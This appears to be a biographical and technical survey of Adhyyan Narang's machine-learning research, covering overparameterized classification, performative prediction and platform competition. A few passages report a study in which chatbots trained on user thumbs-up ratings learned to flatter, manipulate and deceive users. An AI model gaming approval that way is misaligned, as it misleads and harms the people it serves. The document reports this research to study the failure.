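# Adhyyan Narang: from learning theory at Berkeley and the University of Washington to research on manipulation by language models

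## Education, career and the ideas the research builds on

Adhyyan Narang is a machine-learning researcher who earned a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020 and a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2026. Most of his papers prove mathematically when a learning method works, when it fails and how much data it needs. He is best known, though, for an experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained chatbots on simulated user approval and found that they learned to manipulate and deceive. Narang, the third of six authors, ran the evaluations of how harmful the trained models had become.

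Narang writes on his homepage that he aims to develop theory that can guide the engineering of systems with "incomplete information, many agents and many more parameters than data points". His main tools are optimization, game theory and statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from a finite sample of data.

### Degrees and advisers

Narang majored in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, with a minor in theater and performance studies. He stayed for a master's in the department's BLISS Lab, which he finished in 2020 under Anant Sahai. Sahai's fields include machine learning, wireless communication, information theory and signal processing, according to a speaker's biography for Stanford's ISL Colloquium. Narang's master's thesis was about margins in overparameterized models. A margin is the distance between a classifier's boundary and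 the training examples closest to it, and an overparameterized model has more adjustable parameters than training examples.

It is less clear when the research began. Narang's homepage lists Sahai as supervisor for the master's degree and gives no date for the bachelor's. The main paper from the Berkeley years was *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021). Its acknowledgements trace the collaboration to a summer 2019 program on deep learning at the Simons Institute. Neither the homepage nor the paper establishes whether Narang was still an undergraduate that summer. The group first presented its results at a San Diego workshop in February 2020. The three student authors, Vidya Muthukumar, Narang and Vignesh Subramanian, contributed equally, and the faculty authors were Sahai, Mikhail Belkin and Daniel Hsu.

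By the time that paper came out, Narang had moved to the University of Washington for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering under Maryam Fazel and Lillian Ratliff. Fazel works on optimization in machine learning and control, and directs the Institute for Foundations of Data Science, which spans several universities. Ratliff's research, according to her University of Washington page, combines game theory and economics with optimization, machine learning and control. Narang's main work at Washington draws on both advisers' fields to study what happens when several learning systems, each minimizing its own errors, affect one another.

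Narang received the UW-Amazon Hub PhD Fellowship in August 2022. Fazel's University of Washington page lists him among the group's June 2026 graduates, with Ratliff as co-adviser. Its alumni list gives a current post for every other former student and postdoctoral researcher, but not for Narang.

The university's repository holds a 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Feedback Loops in Interactive Machine Learning*, that is almost certainly Narang's, judging by its contents and date. One chapter matches *Efficient Interactive Maximization of BP and Weakly Submodular Objectives* (Narang, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022), and the other matches *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026). Narang is first author of both papers, and the dissertation's year agrees with Fazel's page.

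### Papers outside the main line

Narang kept working with Sahai after moving to Washington. In *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021) studied a well-known weakness of image classifiers and similar systems, which can be right about nearly every ordinary input and still fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error. They built a simple case in which the input is a single number. The model fits a sum of sine and cosine waves through n labelled points, using far more waves than there are points, and an attacker may shift an input by a distance of order 1/n. As n grows, the error rate on ordinary inputs goes to zero, while the error rate under attack can go to one.

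Adversarial examples arise in the toy case without noisy labels, inputs with very many dimensions, or models too limited to express the true pattern, which researchers had often blamed for them. They come from the fitting method, which picks the curve with the smallest parameters among all those that pass through every training point. That curve stays only slightly on the correct side of zero, with sharp dips right beside the training points, so a small change that moves an input into a dip flips the answer. The theorems cover one-dimensional data, and the support for higher dimensions is empirical. In *Classification vs Regression in Overparameterized Regimes*, a set of slides for a talk, Narang (2024) connected this to the earlier Berkeley work by noting that the phenomena that let an overparameterized model classify well also produce adversarial examples.

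A second paper from 2021, with Yue Sun, Fazel and others, is about meta-learning, in which a system learns from many related tasks so that it needs few examples to learn a new one. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

The 2022 paper that matches the first dissertation chapter is about choosing items one at a time when the value of each depends on those already chosen. A value function is submodular if each addition is worth less the more one already has, as with a fifth similar film in a list of recommendations. But some items are worth more after others, as a sequel is to someone who has seen the original. Narang and colleagues extended earlier methods to objectives that mix the two effects, and the paper was published at the Uncertainty in AI conference in 2024.

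In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving a score. The problem is to find a nearly best policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a given set in as few trials as possible. Measuring only how the policies differ can take far fewer trials than measuring how each one behaves, since two policies that agree in most situations need comparing only where they disagree. The researchers proved that measuring differences is enough in contextual bandits, where each decision stands alone, but not in tabular reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situation in which the next decision is made. In the tabular case, the learner must also estimate the behavior of one reference policy, and then how the others differ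 from it. To the researchers' knowledge, their algorithm had the tightest bound then available on the number of trials needed.

### Training data, test data and loss

The Berkeley work belongs to supervised learning, which starts from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input x, say a photograph, with a label y, say "cat" or "dog". A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function ℓ scores how bad each of the model's answers is, and training is the search for a θ that makes the average loss over the n training examples small:

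training loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

A low training loss proves little by itself, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure the loss on test data, a second set of examples kept out of training. A model that does well on the test data is said to generalize.

A model can be trained with one loss and tested with another. In regression, which means predicting a number, the square loss (y − prediction)² usually serves for both. In classification with two classes labelled +1 and −1, the model outputs a number whose sign is the answer, and testing uses the 0-1 loss, which is one for a wrong sign and zero for a right one. That loss is nearly useless for training because a slight change in θ usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so there is no way to tell which direction to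 move θ. Practitioners instead train on substitute losses that respond to small changes, such as the hinge loss, which penalizes wrong answers and also right answers that fall too close to the boundary.

A model can do badly on one loss and perfectly on another. Suppose the correct output is +1 for every input and a model always outputs 0.1. Its square loss is 0.9² = 0.81, not much better than the 1.0 of a model that always outputs zero, but its 0-1 loss is zero because 0.1 has the right sign. Muthukumar and colleagues studied the choice of loss in both training and testing, and proved that some overparameterized models classify new data well but fail at regression.

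### The assumption of one fixed distribution

A good test score is useful only if later inputs resemble the test data. The standard way to secure this is to assume that every example, whether it turns up in training, in testing or in later use, is an independent draw from a single probability distribution P. The quantity of interest is then the expected loss,

R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z = (x, y) drawn from P,

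and the average loss on the test data is an estimate of it. The estimate improves with the square root of the number of test examples. A thousand of them will normally fix a classifier's error rate to within about three percentage points. The 2021 classification paper works inside this assumption.

The assumption suits a weather forecast, since the forecast does nothing to the weather. It suits a navigation app less well. If the app predicts an empty road, drivers take that road, and it fills. To describe such cases, write D(θ) for the distribution that results once a model with parameters θ is in use. The expected loss becomes

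E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

and θ now appears twice. Adjusting the model changes how well it fits the data and also which data arrive. The obvious remedy is to retrain whenever fresh data come in, but this attends only to the fit. Each new version learns from data that the last version helped to produce, and then changes the data again once it is in use. That cycle may or may not settle down, and if it does settle, the result may still be poor.

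Researchers call data of this kind decision-dependent, and they call the mathematical framework for learning from it performative prediction. Narang's central work at Washington drops the assumption of a fixed data distribution and considers several models whose decisions jointly shape the data. The problem can arise even when people don't change their behavior. Narang and colleagues consider users who stay as they are but pick whichever service suits them, so each service learns only about its own customers.

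### Training a language model on ratings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word, given the text so far. The first stage of its training, pre-training, uses a huge amount of existing text and a loss that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. This makes the model good at continuing text but does not reliably make it a useful or safe assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers.

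This second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, someone rates it, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make responses like the well-rated ones more probable and others less probable. The model gets only a score for its response, called the reward, rather than the correct answer it would get in supervised learning. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. A second model learns from many of these comparisons to predict which response people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

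Chatbot users also rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams and colleagues explain why developers would want these ratings: they cost nothing, they track the satisfaction that keeps customers coming back, and they could help a model adapt to each person. Users normally rate one response at a time instead of comparing two, so the 2024 study used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that accepts single good-or-bad labels. The study gathered conversations with the current model, attached the ratings, and updated the model on them, then repeated the process with the updated model.

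Training on ratings has both of the problems described above. First, a thumbs up, like a training loss, is a substitute for what the developer wants. It records that someone liked an answer at the time, but the answer may still have been false or harmed them. Second, the data are not fixed, because each round of conversations comes from a model shaped by the previous round's ratings. The model's words also influence ratings within a conversation, so a chatbot can get better ratings by helping people more, or by flattering or deceiving them. The chatbot study tested whether training would lead a model to flatter or deceive people.

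## Berkeley: why models with more parameters than data can still classify well

Large neural networks can fit noisy training labels exactly and still do well on new data, although statisticians long took a perfect fit as a bad sign. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which Muthukumar and colleagues quote, warns that such a model "is overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly". By 2020 theorists understood how a model could fit noise and still predict well in linear regression, which researchers call benign overfitting. The model needs a few heavily weighted features that carry the true pattern, and many weak ones over which the noise can spread so thinly that it does little harm.

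Muthukumar and colleagues studied the question for classification. Their model turns each input x into a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(x), and outputs the weighted sum φ(x)·α, where α is the list of parameters. The features are random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The true output is z = φ(x)·α*, where α* is unknown, and the label y is the sign of z, flipped with some probability below one half.

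When d exceeds the number of examples n, infinitely many settings of α fit the training labels, so the training method decides which one comes out. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss by small repeated steps, leads from a start at zero on the square loss to minimum-norm interpolation:

minimize ‖α‖ subject to φ(xᵢ)·α = yᵢ for every i,

where ‖α‖ is the Euclidean length of α. On the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, gradient descent converges to the support vector machine (SVM), the classifier with the widest margin:

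minimize ‖α‖ subject to yᵢ × φ(xᵢ)·α ≥ 1 for every i.

The two problems differ only in their constraints. Interpolation requires every training output to equal its label, +1 or −1, while the SVM also allows outputs that have the correct sign and are larger in magnitude. The support vectors are the training points whose outputs exactly equal their labels.

### When every training point is a support vector

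The paper's first theorem is that with enough features nothing overshoots, so the SVM and the minimum-norm interpolator are the same classifier. If all features have equal variance, it suffices that

d > 10 n ln n + n − 1,

and the two then coincide with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For n = 100 the right-hand side is 4,605.2 + 99 = 4,704.2, so 4,705 features are enough, with probability at least 0.98.

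This happens because random vectors with very many coordinates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model can change its output on one training example almost without disturbing the others. Suppose one output were 1.5. Lowering it to 1 would shorten α and barely change the other outputs, so the shortest α leaves no output above 1. With few features, the examples share directions, and raising one output to 1 can push another well above 1. In slides from 2024, Narang explains that a model with many features has enough control to hit every target exactly.

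The group first noticed the effect in plots. They fitted 32 evenly spaced points, a tenth of them mislabeled, with 16,384 sine and cosine features. For some weightings of the features, the SVM's curve lay exactly on top of the interpolator's.

This weakens the case for the usual advice to train classifiers on the hinge or logistic loss, since the square loss gives an identical result in this regime. The theorem is consistent with earlier experiments, by Rifkin in 2002 and later by Hui and Belkin, in which the square loss did about as well as the alternatives. It fits less well with older theory, which attributed the SVM's success to its small number of support vectors.

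The 4,705 figure holds for labels fixed independently of the features, but in a real classification problem the labels depend on the features. A broader version of the theorem covers every possible labeling at once, and unequal features too, but its constants are so large that for 100 examples and equal features it requires roughly 240 million features. The group's own experiments suggested that far fewer would be enough. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) tightened the broader condition and proved a near-converse, showing roughly when the effect must fail. Later work put the transition for equal features near d = 2n ln n, or about 920 features for 100 examples.

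### Right sign, wrong size

The second theorem holds the training method fixed and changes the test. Equal features are no use here, because nothing then tells the model where to look for the pattern. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore used what they call the bi-level ensemble, in which some features have a larger variance than the rest and minimum-norm interpolation leans toward them. Three exponents set its shape as n grows:

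- p > 1 sets the number of features, d = n^p.
- r, at least 0 and below 1, sets the number of favored features, s = n^r.
- q, between 0 and p − r, sets the favored features' share of the total variance, a = n^(−q).

Each favored feature has variance ad/s, and each of the others (1 − a)d/(d − s). A larger q means a weaker preference, until at q = p − r all features are equal. The true signal lies within the favored group. The theorem gives the limits as n goes to infinity:

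| Range of q | Regression loss | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − r | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 − r to 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 |
| From 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 to p − r | 1 | 1/2 |

A model that always answers zero has a regression loss of 1, and one that guesses the sign at random has a classification error of 1/2. In the middle range, then, the model predicts the number z no better than always answering zero, but in the limit it predicts the sign of z perfectly.

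The group ran experiments with p = 3/2, r = 1/2 and n = 529 (23²), which gives 12,167 (23³) features, 23 of them favored. The thresholds are q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, so q = 0.6 is in the middle range. At q = 0.6, the favored features account for only 2.3% of the total variance, but each has a variance of about 12.3, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary feature, a ratio of about 12.6. Narang's slides restate the theorem in terms of this ratio: regression requires it to be much larger than d/n, while classification requires it to be much larger only than the square root of d/n. Here d/n is 23 and its square root is about 4.8.

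The version of the problem built from waves helps explain why classification needs less. The true function is cos(x), and the training data give its value only at n evenly spaced points. Many faster waves, which signal-processing engineers call aliases, pass through exactly the same points, so they can't be told apart from cos(x) using the data alone. Minimum-norm interpolation splits the weight among cos(x) and its aliases because that makes the vector of coefficients shorter. A single coefficient of 1 has length 1, while 24 coefficients of 1/24 fit the same points with a length of about 0.2. Favoring the true wave reduces the splitting but doesn't eliminate it.

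Two quantities describe the outcome. Survival, SU, is the fraction of the true coefficient left after the split. Contamination, CN, is the standard deviation of what the false features add to a prediction on a new input. For Gaussian features Muthukumar and colleagues proved that

regression loss = (1 − SU)² + CN²

classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN).

Regression needs survival (SU) close to 1 and contamination (CN) close to 0. Classification needs only the ratio SU/CN to be large. A prediction can therefore shrink almost to zero and keep its sign, provided contamination shrinks faster.

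The wave version has simple formulas for survival and contamination. At n = 529 and q = 0.6, they give about 0.35 and 0.14. Putting these values into the Gaussian formulas gives a rough estimate of 0.44 for the regression loss and 12% for the classification error. With a million examples and the same exponents, survival falls to 0.20 and contamination to 0.025, which gives a regression loss of 0.64 and an error of 4%. More data makes regression worse and classification better because the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. Convergence is slow, and at 529 examples the model is still some way from the theorem's limits of 1 for regression loss and 0 for classification error.

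Training on signs instead of real numbers multiplies survival by a further √(2/π), about 0.8. Having a tenth of the labels wrong multiplies it by 0.8 again. Neither factor shrinks as n grows, so neither changes the limits.

The classification results are for the interpolator, and they carry over to the SVM only where the two coincide. The 2021 paper's proof that they coincide requires p > 2, which excludes the paper's own example, p = 3/2. In the experiment with 529 points, every training point became a support vector only from about q = 0.7, but the SVM's test error stayed close to the interpolator's throughout. Hsu and colleagues later extended the SVM result to the whole middle range, including p = 3/2.

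It is harder to say how far these results apply beyond the model studied. The model is linear and its features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. The group expected the results to hold for non-Gaussian features that are independent and have similarly thin tails, but the results do not cover kernel methods, where the features can depend on one another in complicated ways. Arguably the most important assumption is that the true signal lies among the favored features, so someone, or some earlier stage of training, must have weighted the right features before the theorem's guarantees apply. The paper does establish that classification can be easier than regression even when the model can represent the true function exactly. Earlier textbook examples of this gap relied on models that could not.

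### The case against margins

Muthukumar and colleagues argued that a wide margin between the training classes is a misleading explanation for the success of the overparameterized classifiers they studied. The explanation was popular, and theorists had proved upper bounds on test error that fall as the margin grows. They had used these bounds to explain boosting, a method that combines many crude classifiers and can keep improving after its training error has reached zero.

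Once every training point is a support vector, the margin is 1/‖α‖. The main term of the standard bound is then 4‖α‖ × ‖Φ‖/n, where ‖Φ‖ measures the overall size of the training features. With equal features, ‖α‖ is about √(n/d) and ‖Φ‖ is about √(nd). The d cancels, so the bound is about 4 however many features there are. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information about the model's error.

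The group also tested whether the margin tracked the test error even if the bound did not, using 32 training points and two kinds of feature. In one, all features were independent and equal; in the other, each feature was a noisy copy of the number that determined the label. Adding features widened the margin in both cases, but the test error rose with the independent features and fell with the noisy copies. This is good evidence against using the margin alone to predict performance. Margins are still relevant, because maximizing the margin of a linear model is the same as minimizing ‖α‖, and the paper's results depend on that minimization. The group accepted that some suitable notion of a large margin might explain good generalization in certain cases, but wanted the evidence to come from direct analysis.

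This part of the paper is the nearest published counterpart to the master's thesis on margins that Narang wrote at Berkeley.

### More classes, other tasks and adversarial examples

Later researchers have mostly taken up the survival and contamination method. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, let the number of classes k grow with the data. Each class then has fewer positive examples, which they found reduces survival by a factor of k but contamination by only √k. With 100 classes, the ratio of survival to contamination, which must be high for correct classification, is ten times smaller. Classification can still succeed where regression fails, as long as there are not too many classes. *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models* (2023) removed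 some unnecessary conditions from that result by bounding both quantities from above and below.

*New Equivalences between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2024) extends the match between the two training methods to kernels and structured features, which the 2021 paper had left open. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) applies the bi-level ensemble to a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels.

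*Task Shift* (2025) reverses the original comparison by examining when a model trained only on class labels can do regression. It gives lower bounds on the error when no real-valued outputs are available and upper bounds when a few are. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (October 2026) continues the side-by-side treatment of the two tasks, fitting one minimum-norm interpolator to real outputs and another to binary labels. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), benign overfitting is far less understood outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

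Narang's own sequel, the 2021 paper on adversarial examples, linked that weakness to the value of q. Narang and colleagues used wave features with a single favored feature, so r = 0. In this model, regression, classification and resistance to attack all succeed when q is below 1. When q is between 1 and p, classification still succeeds, but regression and resistance to attack both fail.

The same analysis showed that wave features keep working for classification past the point where independent features fail, a question the earlier paper had left open. With p = 2, independent features fail at q = 1.5, but wave features work until q = 2 because their contamination is concentrated around the training points and has little effect on most new inputs. That concentration also produces the dips that attackers exploit, which cross zero once the surviving constant part of the signal falls below about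 a sixth of its true height. With evenly spaced training points, an attack can always reach a dip. In experiments with randomly placed points, attacks succeeded about 63% of the time, because the remaining inputs had no training point near enough.

The true function in Narang and colleagues' example is a constant, which fits every training point and which no attacker can flip. They concluded that a robust model was available and that a different training rule might have found it.

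## University of Washington: learning when data respond to the model

At Washington, Narang's subject became models that change the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt had introduced performative prediction in 2020 for a single learner, whose model θ produces data with the distribution D(θ). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set out two standards that such a model can meet. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces:

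θ is the choice of θ′ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

It is performatively optimal if no alternative would do better on the data that the alternative itself would produce:

θ is the choice of θ′ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ′).

The two lines differ only in the last symbol. In the first, the data stay fixed while the learner looks for a better model, and in the second they change with each candidate model. Repeated retraining aims at the first, because each round takes the latest data as given. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model when the loss is smooth and sharply curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. But a stable model need not be optimal, and Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which it has the highest expected loss of any model.

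### A game between learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) extended the framework to several learners who affect one another's data. The same five authors had presented an earlier version, *Learning in Stochastic Monotone Games with Decision-Dependent Data* (2022), at the AISTATS conference. Their poster gives the example of Berkeley and the University of Washington, which each post admission requirements. Applicants tailor their applications to those requirements, and many apply to both, so a change at one university alters the applications the other receives. Similarly, one mapping app's traffic data partly reflect its rivals' advice.

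In the general game, player i chooses a decision xᵢ, and x stands for everyone's decisions together. Player i tries to minimize

Lᵢ(x) = E[ℓᵢ(x, zᵢ)], with zᵢ drawn from Dᵢ(x).

The player controls only xᵢ, but the distribution depends on all of x. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each player's decision is best given the others' decisions, treating the data that all the decisions produce as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each player also accounts for how changing its own decision would change the data.

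A small pricing game, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how far apart the two can be. Two firms sell similar products. Firm i charges xᵢ, its rival charges xⱼ, and demand for firm i's product is

zᵢ = 35 − xᵢ + 0.5xⱼ.

The firm's loss is −zᵢxᵢ + xᵢ², where zᵢxᵢ is its revenue and xᵢ² is a penalty on high prices. Below, "earnings" means revenue minus this penalty.

A firm that retrains treats the latest demand zᵢ as fixed, so its loss is smallest at a price of xᵢ = zᵢ/2. Both firms start at a price of zero, see a demand of 35, and raise the price to 17.5. Demand drops to 26.25, so they cut the price to 13.125. Demand then recovers to about 28.44, and they raise the price to 14.22. The price alternates above and below 14, getting four times closer each round, and settles there. Demand is then 28, and each firm earns 28 × 14 − 14² = 196.

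Either firm could earn more by cutting its price alone. If it charged 10.5 while its rival stayed at 14, its demand would rise to 31.5 and its earnings to 220.5. Retraining misses this cut because it treats demand as fixed at 28, whatever the firm charges. A firm that accounts for the effect of its own price on demand will choose xᵢ so that 4xᵢ = 35 + 0.5xⱼ. Both firms satisfy this at a price of 10, the Nash equilibrium, where each has demand of 30 and earns 200.

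Both firms gain here by moving from the stable price to the Nash price, but this depends on how strongly the rival's price affects demand. If that effect were 0.9 instead of 0.5, each firm would earn about 278 at the stable price and 255 at the Nash price. Firms that ignore their own effect on demand keep prices high, and when customers switch easily between the firms, high prices benefit both.

### Reaching the two equilibria

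Narang and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to the stable equilibrium when

ρ = √(Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²) < 1.

Here γᵢ measures how far player i's data distribution can move for each unit of change in the joint decision, and βᵢ measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of player i's loss. α measures how strongly the losses pull the players toward their best decisions when the data are fixed. In the pricing game, α = 2, β = 1 and γ is about 1.12 for each firm, so ρ is about 0.79 and the theorem applies.

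Finding the Nash equilibrium is harder and needs strong monotonicity. Write g(x) for the list of slopes of each player's expected loss with respect to its own decision, including the effect that runs through the data. The game is strongly monotone if some constant c > 0 satisfies

(g(x) − g(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ c‖x − x′‖²

for every pair of joint decisions. This does for a game what a bowl shape does for a single loss. There is only one Nash equilibrium, and if every player follows its own slope downhill in small steps, the group as a whole gets closer to it. In games without this property, players who each follow their own slope can circle forever or drift apart.

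A game that is strongly monotone when its data are held fixed may not be once the data respond. Narang and colleagues showed that it remains strongly monotone if ρ is below 1/2 and the part of the slope that runs through the data meets a separate monotonicity condition. The constant c is then (1 − 2ρ)α. A game can fail this test and still be strongly monotone. The pricing game fails because its ρ is 0.79, but a direct calculation shows that it is strongly monotone with c = 3.5.

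The paper compares three ways for players to find the Nash equilibrium. In the derivative-free method, each player nudges its decision in a random direction, observes the resulting loss, and steps the other way by an amount proportional to that loss. The method needs no model of how the data respond, but one loss value per round gives a player little information when there are many decisions to adjust. To bring the expected squared distance from the equilibrium below ε, the method needs on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the total number of decision variables. The poster calls this rate "usually prohibitively slow in practice".

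The stochastic gradient method is faster, needing about d/ε samples, but it assumes that data respond to decisions in a straight line:

zᵢ = ζᵢ + Aᵢxᵢ + A₋ᵢx₋ᵢ,

where ζᵢ is a random part that nobody's decision affects, x₋ᵢ is the other players' decisions, and the matrices Aᵢ and A₋ᵢ say how strongly the data respond. A player who knows Aᵢ can supply the term that retraining leaves out. In the pricing game Aᵢ is −1. The slope that retraining uses is 2xᵢ − zᵢ, which is zero at the stable price of 14, while the full slope is 3xᵢ − zᵢ. At 14 the full slope is 42 − 28 = 14, which tells the firm to cut its price.

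The adaptive method keeps the straight-line assumption but doesn't require players to know the matrices. They estimate the matrices from past decisions and the data that followed, then take gradient steps as though the estimates were correct. This method also needs about d/ε samples.

### The ride-share experiment

Narang and colleagues tested the three methods in a simulated competition between Uber and Lyft, built on ride data from 11 pickup locations in Boston. Each company chose how far to move its price above or below a nominal value at each location. The simulation took base demand from the dataset and adjusted it with the straight-line formula, so that demand for a company's rides fell when it raised its price and rose when its rival did. Higher revenue lowered a company's loss, and large price changes raised it.

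The derivative-free method did worst, as the theory predicts, and the other two approached the Nash equilibrium at similar speeds. With 11 prices for each company, d is 22. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, d²/ε² is 4.84 million and d/ε is 2,200.

The simulation used the same straight-line response that the two faster methods assume. It is therefore a fair test of how the methods compare when their assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence that riders follow the formula.

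### Relaxing the assumptions

Later researchers have tried to relax the assumption of a straight-line response and the condition on ρ. In *Online Performative Gradient Descent for Learning Nash Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games*, Zhu, Fang and Yang (2023) still look for the Nash equilibrium but use a more general parametric model of the players' effect on the data.

The condition on ρ is harder to meet with more players. If βᵢγᵢ/α has the same value for all n players, ρ is that value times √n, so with 100 players the shared value has to be below 0.1. The condition is also hard to check. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, point out that a player who doesn't know how the data respond can't establish β, and that the number of samples needed to measure shifts in the distribution grows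 exponentially with the dimension of the data.

They instead directly measure how much the slope of each player's loss changes when the data shift. Players can estimate this sensitivity during retraining, which converges if α is larger than the combined sensitivities. When α is too small, the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues adjusts the loss functions until α is large enough. In three simulated games, including a ride-share market, they report lower losses and faster convergence than with five existing methods. But changing a loss function can change the equilibrium. In the pricing game, doubling the penalty on high prices would raise α from 2 to 4 but also lower the stable price from 14 to about 7.8.

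Farina and Perdomo drop the condition on ρ. They were concerned with cases where a small change in the prediction can change the data abruptly. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and graduation rates differ sharply on the two sides of it. In an extreme version, a prediction of one half or less always makes the outcome 1, and a higher prediction always makes it 0. No single prediction is stable, and retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

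Farina and Perdomo's solution is to keep every model that training produces and pick one at random each time. They proved that if every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the random mixture of the players' past decisions is approximately stable, however many players there are and however strongly they affect the data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the extreme example, training on all past data instead of only the latest makes the predictions approach one half, which is also the optimal answer.

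This is a large gain in generality, but only for stability. The mixture is stable in that no fixed alternative would have done better on the data that arrived, but this comparison ignores how the alternative would have changed the data. In the pricing game, the method would lead both firms to 14 rather than 10.

### Users who choose their platform

In the games above, people react to what the learners do. Narang and colleagues later studied a market in which users do not change and only choose a platform. With probability τ, a user goes to the platform they already prefer, out of habit or brand loyalty. Otherwise, they go to the platform whose model has the lowest loss for them. Only the chosen platform sees the user's data and updates its model, taking one gradient step.

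Su and Dean, who introduced this learning procedure, had already shown that it converges. Narang and colleagues gave a different proof, based on the sum of the platforms' losses, each measured on the users that platform sees. Although the platforms update separately and their user groups keep shifting, the updates tend to lower this sum, so the procedure converges.

The sum leaves out how a platform would perform for users it never sees. Narang and colleagues proved that if τ is at least 1/2, then for any two numbers ε < Γ, there is a market in which some model has an average loss of at most ε over the whole population, yet the procedure leads at least one platform to a model whose average loss is Γ or more. They call this the overspecialization trap. With so much loyalty in the market, each platform ends up serving its own loyal users better than any rival does. Users who choose by quality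 then pick the same platform as those who choose by habit, and no platform sees another platform's users. In the market they constructed for the proof, the trapped platform has zero loss on its own users.

When τ is below 1/2, there may be several end points, and which one the platforms reach depends on where they start. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but large gaps also appeared in the experiments at τ = 0.3.

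### Borrowing labels from other models

The remedy, which Narang calls Peer Probing, relies on descriptions of users often being easier to get than their answers. A streaming service knows the cast and genre of every film and the general demographics of viewers, but it doesn't know how a non-subscriber would rate a film. It can get a prediction from a competitor's model, for example by opening an account with the competitor. In the algorithm, a platform samples descriptions from the whole population, collects other models' predictions for each one, and uses the median prediction as a substitute label. It gathers these labels once, at the start, and then trains on them along with its own users' data. A weight p controls how much the substitute labels count.

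The procedure still converges, whatever the quality of the labels, but the quality of the result depends on which models provide them. If more than half of the other models are close to the best model for the whole population, using the median of all their answers gives a good result, because a minority of bad answers can't move the median far. If the platform knows of one good market leader, it can use only that model's answers.

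It can also do without a generally good model if it knows which platform each kind of user prefers and sends each query there. This works if the other platforms have already specialized, because each then fits its own users at least as well as any single model for everyone would. The answers it gets are therefore at least as accurate, on average, as those of the best single model.

For the squared loss, and with enough queries, the probing platform's loss over the whole population is at most a constant times

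((p + 1)/p) × ε + B,

where ε is now the loss of the best single model and B is the mean squared error of the borrowed labels. With p = 1 the first term is 2ε, and with p = 0.1 it is 11ε. So there is a ceiling where previously there was none, but it is only as low as B allows. A platform that copies a poor market leader will take on the leader's mistakes.

Narang and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from 69,474 MovieLens users, employment records for 38,221 people in the 2018 Alabama census data, and Amazon reviews from nine product categories. In the census test, five platforms competed and one probed the others. At τ = 0.7, the probing platform's accuracy over the whole population rose from about 60% without probing to about 78% at p = 0.8, within about a percentage point of a model trained on everyone. On MovieLens, the probing platform's squared error fell from about 6.2 to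 3.5. Census accuracy was about 68% with five borrowed labels, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100, so a few queries were enough. Probing still helped when some queries went to the wrong platform.

The film and census experiments used real data, but the researchers assigned the loyalties themselves by grouping people with similar features and matching each group to a platform. This makes each platform's loyal users alike, which encourages specialization. Real brand loyalty may divide people less neatly. The proofs cover only linear models, although a census experiment with small neural networks showed the same pattern. They also assume that the borrowed labels come from a fixed snapshot of the other models. The process might become unstable if platforms kept querying one another while all of them were still learning, and Narang and colleagues leave that case open.

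### The dissertation

*Feedback Loops in Interactive Machine Learning* lists Narang as the author on its title page. Its two technical chapters cover Peer Probing and choosing items in sequence, but not the multiplayer game. Both chapters concern learners whose actions or current state determine what data they get.

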